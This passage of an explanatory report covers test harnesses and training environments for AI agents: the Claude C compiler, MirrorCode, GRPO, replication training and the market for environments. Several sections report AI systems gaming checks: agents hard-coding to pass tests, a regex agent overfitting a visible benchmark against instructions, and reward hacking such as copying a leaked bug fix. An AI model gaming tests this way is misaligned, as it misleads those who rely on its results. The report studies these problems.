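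Pairwise methods compare two replies instead of scoring each one alone. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge describes how two replies differ, writes criteria about those differences and then compares the replies on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). If only one reply rambles, the judge can add a criterion for that, even though nobody anticipated it. Comparing every pair among 16 replies would take 120 comparisons, so during training the system picks one reply at random and compares the other 15 with it.

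On four benchmarks of preferred answers, the pairwise version averaged 89.4% and a version that scored each reply separately averaged 86.1%. When Jia and colleagues used the two versions for training, the models averaged 71.3 and 69.4 on five other benchmarks. A model trained with a conventional reward model, which gives each reply a single score without stated criteria, averaged 68.4. Most of the improvement over that model came from one of the five benchmarks. A pairwise judge also can't penalise a fault that both replies share, so it may not detect that all the replies are gradually getting longer.

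Another option is to stop training before the gaming gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write replies with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same replies without the rubric. This gap shrank as the model learned what the rubric rewarded, and stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. Developers can measure the gap without a second judge. The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when it could read the rubric, higher than any trained version scored without it. When a rubric is available at the time of use, showing it to the model may work better than training on it, as the first drafts in Anthropic's experiment also suggest.

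*Rubric Curriculum RL* combines pairwise comparison with criteria that change during training. The judge gradually introduces new qualities, so the model has less time to learn the weaknesses of any one list. The paper reports that other methods stopped improving within a few hundred steps, while this one kept improving past 1,000. Human readers preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence of real improvement than a score from another model judge, but it doesn't show how well training with a fixed rubric would have done with the same readers.

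## How far can an AI agent get when it works against a good test harness?

The pages in Anthropic's design experiment improved because one agent kept telling another what was wrong with them. For most programs, tests can give this feedback instead. An agent with good tests can write code, run the tests, fix whatever failed, and repeat this for days without a person's help.

Its progress depends heavily on the harness, which is the software around the agent that sets up its work, runs the checks and reports the results. A harness for long unsupervised projects has five main jobs:

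- **Provide a clean workspace.** The agent's mistakes shouldn't damage anything else, and leftovers from earlier attempts shouldn't affect the results.
- **Run the checks quickly.** An agent that waits an hour for each result gets 24 results a day, and one that waits a minute gets 1,440.
- **Report failures briefly.** A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and pages of test output leave less room for anything useful.
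- **Block changes that break earlier work.** Otherwise an agent can add one feature, break another, and go round in circles.
- **Divide the work.** Extra agents help only if they work on different problems.

### The Claude C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he built a harness of this kind and used it to have 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. He wanted the compiler to be written in Rust and to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He specified a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents. They had no internet access, and the compiler could use no outside code except Rust's standard library.

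The agents worked for two weeks, ran nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites for C compilers. It can build a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor, though with some help from GCC on one of them. It can also compile the game Doom and large programs such as the database SQLite.

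Each agent ran in a loop. A session began in a fresh container (an isolated workspace) with a copy of the shared code. The agent chose a task, worked on it and merged its changes into the shared code, and then the loop started another session. One agent accidentally killed the program running its loop, which is a good reason to keep agents in containers. The agent had no memory of earlier sessions, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project. When stuck on a bug, they often also kept a list of failed approaches.

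The agents divided up the work without a leader. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If another agent had already claimed that task, the version-control software made the second agent choose a different one. Carlini also gave a few agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicated code, speeding up the compiler and writing documentation.

He designed the test reports for a language model to read. The harness printed a few lines at most and saved the details in a log file, with each error and its cause on one line so that an agent could search for it. Claude also could not tell how much time had passed and would spend hours running tests, so the harness offered a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same each time an agent ran it, so a drop in an agent's score could not come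 from drawing harder tests.

Late in the project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones. In response, Carlini added continuous integration, which tests every change automatically, and stricter rules to stop changes that broke existing code.

The $20,000 covers only the use of the model. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because an agent will solve whatever problem the tests define. He collected test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests for mistakes he saw the agents make. The model also mattered. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The 16 agents used its successor, Opus 4.6.

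### How the kernel became many small tasks

The agents could easily divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. The Linux kernel was harder to divide because it was one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

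Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference implementation. The kernel consists of thousands of files, and a compiler translates each one separately before another program joins the results. A single kernel can therefore contain some files that GCC compiled and some that the new compiler did. The method works as follows:

1. The harness picks a small random share of the files and compiles them with the new compiler. GCC compiles the rest.
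2. The harness joins all the files into one kernel and runs it.
3. If the kernel works, the new compiler probably handled its files correctly, and the bug must be somewhere else.
4. If the kernel fails, the harness recompiles some of the suspect files with GCC and tries again. If that cures the failure, at least one of the files it just switched was faulty. If not, a faulty file remains among the others.
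5. The harness repeats this until few suspects remain, and an agent fixes the bug.

Suppose, for example, that the kernel has 3,000 files and the new compiler gets 30 of them wrong. A kernel built entirely with the new compiler fails until the agents have fixed all 30, so the test result is the same after 29 fixes as after none. If the new compiler handles only 100 random files in each build, the kernel has about a 36% chance of containing no faulty ones. That chance rises to 60% after the agents fix 15 of the 30, so the share of kernels that work now measures progress.

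When one of these kernels fails, halving the 100 suspect files about seven times is enough to find a faulty one. The agents also stop getting in each other's way, because two agents with separate random samples have only about a 3% chance of sharing a faulty file.

This procedure can miss bugs that appear only when the new compiler handles two particular files together, and the agents ran into such pairs. Testing every pair would be impractical, since 3,000 files make about 4.5 million pairs. Carlini used delta debugging, which starts with a large group of files that fails, removes some, and keeps the smaller group if it still fails. This repeats until removing anything more would make the failure disappear.

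The method needs a trusted version of the program whose parts can be swapped for new ones. Projects that rewrite old software often have one. A developer used AI agents to rebuild the source code of the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and could compare each rebuilt function with the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the functions now match byte for byte.

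When the parts can't be swapped, engineers can still compare the two whole programs, as in the Zopfli translation. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes doing this while moving a 40,000-line simulator of underground reservoirs, which had no tests, from Fortran 77 to C++.

### What the compiler's tests did not measure

The test suites checked whether the compiler translated programs correctly, but gave little information about how fast the translated programs ran. Those programs were slower than the ones GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini also judged the compiler's own code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's standard.

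The compiler also relied on GCC for some steps. On the x86 processors found in most PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's code took up more than 60 kilobytes, so it leaves this stage to GCC. It also had no reliable assembler or linker, the programs that finish the translation, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

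Chris Lattner, who created the compilers LLVM and Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls the compiler a competent textbook design, like something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. But several design choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem. Ben's Bites' *Claude's C Compiler shows AI elevates the role of human judgment* summarises the complaint as hard-coding things to pass tests. Lattner expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its tests, and its list of reported bugs seemed to confirm this.

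Lattner also points out that the code of GCC and LLVM was in Claude's training data, and that the agents had in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. He doesn't hold this against them, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang. But we can learn less about harnesses from the project because the agents already knew in detail how to build a compiler. They might make much less progress on a kind of program nobody has written before, even with an equally good harness.

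In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the software engineer Dan Luu measured how misleading visible tests can be. He left an agent in a loop for a month to write a fast regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. He told it not to tailor its work to the benchmark but barely supervised it. By the end, its engine ran 1.4 times as fast on that benchmark as Rust's standard engine, which is probably the fastest in general use. On a second benchmark the agent hadn't worked against, it was 10 times slower, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up waiting. When he told the agent that hidden benchmarks would also be used to judge its work, more of its improvements carried over.

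Held-out tests can't help with qualities that no test covers. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark of larger programming tasks, reports how often a model's code works and how often it both works and meets standards of taste and design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these scores:

| Model | Code works | Code works and is well designed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
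| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

Of the models compared, GPT-5.5 is the most likely to write code that works but the least likely to write code that both works and is well designed. A team that needs both but tests only whether the code works would therefore pick the wrong model.

### MirrorCode

Carlini's agents wrote one program while he kept improving the tests. MirrorCode tests a similar ability on 25 programs, under fixed rules. Two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, developed it to find out how large a software project AI can complete alone. The agent can run an existing program but can't see its source code, and must write a new program that behaves identically (Epoch AI, *MirrorCode*). The existing programs include Unix utilities, cryptographic tools and interpreters for programming languages. One of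 them, Apple's configuration language Pkl, has 61,000 lines of code (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*).

The agent can run the original program on any input, so it always has a test oracle. It also gets documentation and a set of example tests, and it can score its own code on the examples as often as it wants. When it submits, the harness also runs held-out tests, which make up 34% of the total on average. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, and the whole attempt fails if one test fails. Epoch AI scores each program on a separate system where the original isn't present, so a submission can't run the original and copy its output. Its researchers also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

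In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of tools for studying evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, and Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. The attempt failed under MirrorCode's rule because even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, which covered an unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI reasonably calls this near-perfect, and few users would notice the difference.

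Many programming benchmarks cap model costs at $1 to $10 per task, but a run on one of MirrorCode's largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A limit that low would have stopped such runs long before the agent had done all it could.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, at 56%. GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none completed any of the largest, though failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The June scores probably understate what AI can do now, since newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra lead the software-engineering rankings in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not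 on software engineering*.

The programs are open source, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that agents succeeded on several programs with no sign of it and failed on some with signs of it, so memorisation may have helped but can't explain most of the results.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, sets similar tasks but gives agents much less help. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the agent again has documentation and a program it can run but not read. However, it never sees the tests and must stop after six hours or a thousand steps. In Meta's first trial, none of nine models fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. MirrorCode's example tests and longer runs probably explain part of the difference in results. But the two benchmarks also use different programs, and ProgramBench's include very large ones such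 as the video software FFmpeg, so the comparison can't show how much the tests alone matter.

### Why do agents do so well on these tasks?

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that an easy check helps in two ways, because AI companies can use it in training and the agent can use it while it works. An agent that misunderstands something or makes a poor choice will see a test fail and can try again, so its mistakes are rarely fatal. If nobody supplies tests, the agent can often write its own and use them to improve its program.

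Some tasks offer only one of these benefits. For example, a company can train a model on forecasts of past events, but the model can't look up the outcome while making a real forecast. Greenblatt thinks agents do only a little better on tasks like this than on tasks that nobody can check easily, and much worse than on tasks they can check themselves. If he is right, most of the advantage comes from agents being able to check their work while doing it.

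He measures the advantage with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. On software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, he estimates the horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected a ratio of about 4, and thinks a ratio well above 100 is plausible. As of March 2026, he put the horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years, assuming the agent could spend about as much as the human work would cost.

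These long horizons don't mean that agents are reliable. Greenblatt expected that even at the end of 2026, the longest tasks on which agents succeed 90% of the time would take a person only hours or days. The size of this gap says something about how agents fail. Suppose an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* would be e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate of fatal mistakes, and the ratio of the two horizons would be

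ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

An agent that succeeded 90% of the time on one-day tasks would then succeed half the time on tasks of about a week and a half. Greenblatt's estimates are much further apart than that, probably because some tasks include a part the agent can't do however often it tries, such as a design choice that needs good judgement, while other tasks of the same length don't. He says the success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks.

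Greenblatt's own trials fit this. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, with an hour or two of written guidance. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, although the code was poor and he had to remind them to keep going. He also gave them an AI research task that was just as easy to check, but the starting point was already well optimised and progress needed good ideas. On that task they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by trying small adjustments. Greenblatt hasn't said what the tasks were, so others can't check these estimates.

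#### Easy to check or easy to divide?

One reply to Greenblatt is that these tasks are also unusually easy to split up. A series of engineers, each working for a few days and then leaving, could probably rebuild a program that would take one person a year. With the original program and a set of tests, each newcomer could pick a failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing piece and rerun the tests to make sure nothing else had broken. If an agent's horizon is measured by how long each worker has to stay on the project, it might be only a few days or a week.

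Greenblatt broadly accepts this, but answers that a team of agents with a one-week horizon, in this sense, could still speed up a great deal of work, and that AI may become better than people at picking up a project from notes. A reader of *The Epoch Brief* similarly objects that most of MirrorCode's programs are collections of standard functions that an agent can write one by one.

If the check itself produces the gains, a good harness should bring large gains on almost any newly checkable task. If easy division matters more, the gains will be smaller for work whose parts all depend on one another, such as designing an algorithm. Carlini's kernel provides some evidence that division matters more. His agents could already test whether the kernel worked, but 16 of them made no better progress than one until he found a way to divide the task. However, a single agent might have fixed the bugs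 one after another, given more time.

Another researcher looked for the cause in METR's records of agents at work. GPT-5.4 graded each of METR's tasks on about 25 features, including whether an agent could check its score easily, whether it could improve the work in small steps, and whether the task needed new ideas. The researcher then compared these grades with how much better or worse four leading models did on each task than the time humans take would predict. Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on only one of three measures.

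This is weak evidence against Greenblatt, because every task in METR's set is a computing task with automatic scoring. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players would struggle to show whether height helps in basketball, since nearly all of them are tall. The researcher also checked only some of GPT-5.4's grades by hand. He or she still believes agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others.

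Comparisons with ordinary office work cover a wider range of tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Those tasks are harder to check than MirrorCode's, but they also differ in many other ways, which leaves unclear how much the difficulty of checking affected the results. A more direct test would have the same agents rebuild the same programs, with the example tests available in some runs and hidden in others, and then repeat the comparison on programs whose parts are hard to separate.

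## How does an automated check become a training signal?

Tests guided the agents that wrote the C compiler, but only the compiler improved, because every session began with the same model. Training uses test results to change the model itself, so that it also does better on later tasks.

Take the meeting-room exercise, with its twenty lists and stored answers. One step of training works like this:

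1. The training software gives the model the exercise.
2. The model writes eight programs. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token at random, using probabilities it calculates from the text so far. The eight programs therefore differ.
3. The checker runs each program on the twenty lists. A program that gets them all right earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0.
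4. The software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Tokens from the better attempts become slightly more likely, and tokens from the worse ones slightly less likely.

A real step covers many tasks at once, and training repeats it with new tasks dozens or thousands of times.

### How the update works

A widely used method for adjusting the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a mathematics model. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. In the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives, an attempt's advantage is

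A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. R can come from tests, a proxy metric or a rubric.

If two of the eight programs pass, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it calculates the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Older methods trained a second neural network to predict how well the model would do, then compared each result with that prediction. GRPO compares each result with the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

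Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Training tries to increase the average, over all the tokens, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" stops ρ from counting as less than 1 − ε or more than 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a passing program had a probability of 10%, the formula rewards raising it to 12% but no further. This keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. The standard version also includes a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy of the model.

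Since all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, a pointless line in a passing program gets as much credit as the line that solved the problem. This partly evens out over many attempts, because pointless lines turn up in failing programs too, but sharing credit this way still makes learning slow, especially on long tasks. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text and gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a result. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and that much only if passing and failing were equally likely.

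### Why task builders aim for middling difficulty

If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The table shows the advantages for different numbers of passes. The last two columns leave out the division by the standard deviation, as some newer versions of the method do.

| Passes out of 8 | Each pass | Each failure | Each pass, undivided | Each failure, undivided |
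|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

A single pass among seven failures gets the largest advantage, which is a problem if the checker passed that attempt by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, points out that dividing by the standard deviation adds weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. Leaving out the division reduces this effect.

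For a 2026 study in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI labs and environment companies. Several wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts, but a 73% chance in 64, which explains this preference. If a model never passes, the task may also be impossible, so one founder wanted a person to solve it first without seeing the answer. A lab might drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones. Builders also need a range of difficulties, because the model becomes able to solve some of the harder tasks as it improves.

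Partial credit can give the model something to learn from when a task is still too hard to solve fully. Suppose none of the eight programs gets all twenty lists right, but six get 8 right and two get 16. All-or-nothing scoring gives every program 0. If the reward is the share of right answers, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. The advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. However, dividing by the standard deviation has made the push towards a program that fails four lists as strong as the earlier push towards one that works.

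Another kind of partial credit rewards individual steps. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, Microsoft Research, July 2026) trained a model to operate websites in attempts of up to 50 steps. A model judge compared the screenshots and gave a step 1 point if it had an effect that the next step built on. Steps such as repeats, errors and aimless scrolling got 0. Step points alone could have taught the model to take many useful-looking steps without finishing the job. To limit this, the researchers withheld the final step's point if the whole attempt failed and penalised stopping with the wrong result.

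Developers can also use a checker for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require reinforcement learning. A stronger model attempts each task, the checker discards the failures, and a weaker model learns to imitate the successful attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer this method because reinforcement learning is hard to run at a large scale. But Pandya and colleagues explain that the weaker model sees few of the mistakes it will make itself, so it doesn't learn how to recover from them.

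### Where the tasks come from

A benchmark for AI agents usually has a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that this is enough to measure a model but not nearly enough to train one. Companies and researchers therefore look for ways to produce tasks and checkers in bulk.

One source of checks is the history of open-source software. When programmers fix a bug, they often add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. An environment builder can restore the old code, ask a model to fix the bug, and use that test as the checker. The older tests must still pass too. Getting the old code to run at all is much of the work. In *MindForge*, Chen, Chawa and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents and tried them on about 3,900 bug fixes and other changes in four programming languages. Builders also have to remove flaky tests,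 which can pass one time and fail the next on the same code, because they would reward attempts at random. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) was left with 3,472 such tasks after filtering two public collections.

Builders can also create an environment in which they know the answers. For office work, this is often a copy of a familiar application. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes imitation websites whose contents a program can set, inspect and reset. The same email site can start with an empty inbox for one task and a huge backlog for another, and many copies of the model can practise at once without seeing one another's changes. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes similar environments that also cover scientific, engineering and creative software.

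For planning tasks, a builder can start from a problem that mathematicians know how to solve. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) turns a standard stock-control problem into a story about restocking hardware, and a routing problem into one about school logistics. A program can compute the right answer to the underlying problem, as the slow, exact solver did for the route planner on small maps.

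### Replication training

Existing software can also supply tasks, because a model can try to copy it. Mechanize, a San Francisco company that builds RL environments and sells them to AI labs, calls this replication training. When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company, they said it aimed to enable the full automation of the economy. Two months later, they predicted in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that replication training would be the next paradigm in AI.

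In each task, the model gets a detailed specification and must write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The existing program is the reference implementation, as in MirrorCode, but someone still has to choose inputs that test the copy thoroughly. Barnett and colleagues expected such tasks to teach models to follow long instructions precisely, notice their own mistakes and keep working until they finish.

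Barnett and colleagues argued for replication mainly because it could supply enough tasks. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could handle many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for because it had learned from an enormous variety of text. They thought reinforcement learning would have a similar effect if models practised in thousands of varied environments. DeepSeek-R1, a leading model at the time, had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. Raising the computing power for reinforcement learning a thousandfold, to match what the largest models used in pre-training, would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. Nobody could write that many by hand, but replication tasks can be based on the large amount of software already on the internet.

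Mechanize keeps its commercial work confidential, but it published a similar task in May 2026. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) asks a model to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that lets a computer play games made for that console. The console has no source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same game. The checker feeds recorded button presses to the new emulator and to Mesen2, an existing emulator known for its accuracy, and compares every frame.

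The forecast has partly come true. MirrorCode and ProgramBench now use replication to evaluate models, and some researchers also train models on it. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,648 of 30,459 GitHub repositories into replication environments. AI agents wrote the tests, and the researchers' software then removed any that the original program failed, that gave different results on repeated runs, that a dummy program could pass, or whose conditions were too weak.

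They then fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on attempts at these tasks, which raised its score on ProgramBench from 34.87% to 42.84% of tests passed. Giving the untrained model a better working routine helped more, raising its score to 55.71%. In this routine, one session studies the original program, another writes the copy, and later sessions compare the two and correct the differences. The trained model scored 56.25% with the same routine, so training added about eight points without the routine but only about half a point with it. Perhaps the model mostly learned habits that the routine also supplies. The experiment trained the model by imitation, so it doesn't show what large-scale reinforcement learning on the same tasks would do.

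Google has made the largest known deal with Mechanize. In August 2026 it was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google planned to license Mechanize's technology non-exclusively and hire some of its staff. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal by 12 September and that Besiroglu had been working at its AI lab DeepMind since August. The deal shows that a leading lab thinks Mechanize's skills are valuable. It is much weaker evidence about replication training, because AI labs rarely disclose which tasks they train on, and Mechanize also builds other kinds of environment.

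Barnett and colleagues never expected replication alone to automate all work. Programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly, and a model that only copies never has to decide what to build. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), they had already said it is much harder to grade whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't know exactly what they want.

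### The trade in environments

Barber and Denain's interviews give the following prices. The figure for a simple website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its checker | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 for complex software tasks |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
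| A contract with an AI lab | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

A lab that wants to be the only customer pays four or five times as much. An expensive copy of an application can still be good value, because it can support hundreds of tasks. If the copy of Slack is used for 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

Labs also pay for the computing power used in training. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), Mechanize's founders estimated that an attempt at a task would soon take 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million. With 64 attempts in a group, that comes to $480 each time a lab trains on the task, or $2,400 if it uses the task in five training runs. They argued that it makes little sense to save money on a task and then waste $2,400 of computing on it, and predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize sells expensive tasks,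 so it had an interest in this conclusion. Barber and Denain heard mostly lower prices before the year was up.

Total spending on environments is still large. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. Computing costs far more. OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

Many of the sellers are specialised start-ups. Others, such as Mercor and Surge, used to sell mainly human-labelled data and can quickly find hundreds of experts to write tasks. The two groups are starting to merge, and Mercor bought the environment company Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). AI labs also build environments themselves, partly to keep their plans secret. Software companies are natural partners because they know their own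 products best. Interviewees expected strong growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named reward hacking as the main quality problem. For example, a model may find the real bug fix in a later version of the code that the environment's builder forgot to remove. One founder said that making a task safe against reward hacking takes many rounds of checking. A researcher at a lab complained that most copies of websites are hastily made with AI and too buggy to be useful. Builders also struggle to manage large teams of contractors, who may have a language model write the tasks they are paid to write themselves. Most of the interviewees sell or buy environments, and all spoke anonymously, so their remarks are better evidence of what people in the industry worry about than of how common each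 problem is.

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes similar faults, drawn from more than half a year of reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Some tests check how the agent did the work instead of whether it succeeded, for instance by looking for a software library that the instructions never mentioned. Some tasks are hard only because they demand an elaborate output format, so an agent can fail by putting a dollar sign in front of a number. In others, the task writer's own solution relies on a fact the agent cannot discover. Bercovich recommends reading the records of failed attempts to find out whether the task was hard or just unfair.

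### Does the quality of an environment matter?

*Echoverse* provides some of the best public evidence that an automated check can become a training signal. Pandya and colleagues built working imitations of ten kinds of application, including email, online banking, health records and a site for booking places to stay. They added two sets of practice pages, one for choosing dates and one for using search filters, because their model often failed at both.

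AI agents did most of the building. From a few example tasks, they wrote a specification and a list of claims that a program could check, such as what should happen when a user cancels a booking. They built the application and repaired it until at least 95% of the claims held. Then they wrote tasks about people and items in the application's database. Another agent, which could also read the application's code, confirmed that each task was possible.

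The checker compares the application's database before and after an attempt. If the task was to book a flat for four people, the new records must contain that booking. A language model makes the final comparison, so that an answer of $288 can match a stored value of $287.62. The model is given only the result and the reference, not the agent's account of its work, which makes it harder to fool.

For the main experiment, GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and the checker kept 21,009 successful attempts. Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on these. Its average score over fourteen sets of test tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. These test tasks came from the same applications or the same kinds of practice page as the training tasks. The model improved less on real websites, from 66.5% to 71.5% on one benchmark. The researchers then used reinforcement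 learning on five of the applications, with eight attempts per task, using only tasks that the fine-tuned model had solved one to three times in four attempts. In a single training run of 50 steps, its score on 125 new tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of about a dozen tasks.

These results show that the environments worked, but not which of their qualities mattered. To find out, Pandya and colleagues trained one model on shallow environments, with short, self-contained tasks, and another on deep ones, in which early actions affect what the agent can do later. They tested both models on two real websites.

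| | Before training | Shallow environments | Deep environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

Each site has only a few dozen tasks, so a change of five points on Allrecipes is a task or two. The gain on Hugging Face is more convincing. The model trained on deep environments also ran out of steps on 9 of the 37 tasks there, down from 15.

The clearest example of a repair comes from EchoStay, the booking site, where agents couldn't reliably operate the guest-count control. When they tried to change the number, the site silently kept the default, so the booking was wrong even if the agent did everything else correctly. A human tester might never have noticed, because people could use the control without trouble. Fixing the control raised the share of affected bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%.

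A fault like this does more damage in training than in a test. If every attempt at a booking fails, GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero, and fine-tuning has no successful attempts to imitate. If a few attempts succeed by avoiding the broken control, the model may learn to avoid a feature that works on real sites.

Pandya and colleagues trained one model on EchoStay before a round of repairs and another after it. The first scored 16.2% and the second 38.5%. However, the repairs also changed the tasks and the checker, and they tested each model on its own version of the site, so some of the improvement may come from a fairer test rather than a better model. Testing both models on the repaired site would have helped to separate the two effects. The researchers did forbid repairs that made a task's goal easier, which rules out the simplest way of raising the score.

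Other applications had different faults. On the forum site, repairs to the pages and faster loading allowed agents to solve 36 of 37 tasks they had always failed. On the team-chat site, the checker no longer matched the data in the application. It could grade only 34% of the tasks before the repair and 99% after it.

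## How accurate must a check be, and how accurate are those in use?

The team-chat site's checker obviously failed, because it couldn't grade most of the tasks. A faulty checker is usually harder to notice, because it grades every attempt and gets only some of the grades wrong. The harm depends on how often the checker errs, whether it tends to pass bad attempts or fail good ones, whether its errors follow a pattern, and how hard the task is for the model.

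### How errors weaken the reward

Take a checker that gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let *a* be its false-pass rate, the share of bad attempts it accepts, and *b* its false-fail rate, the share of good attempts it rejects. A good attempt earns 1 − *b* on average and a bad one earns *a*, so good work earns more than bad work by

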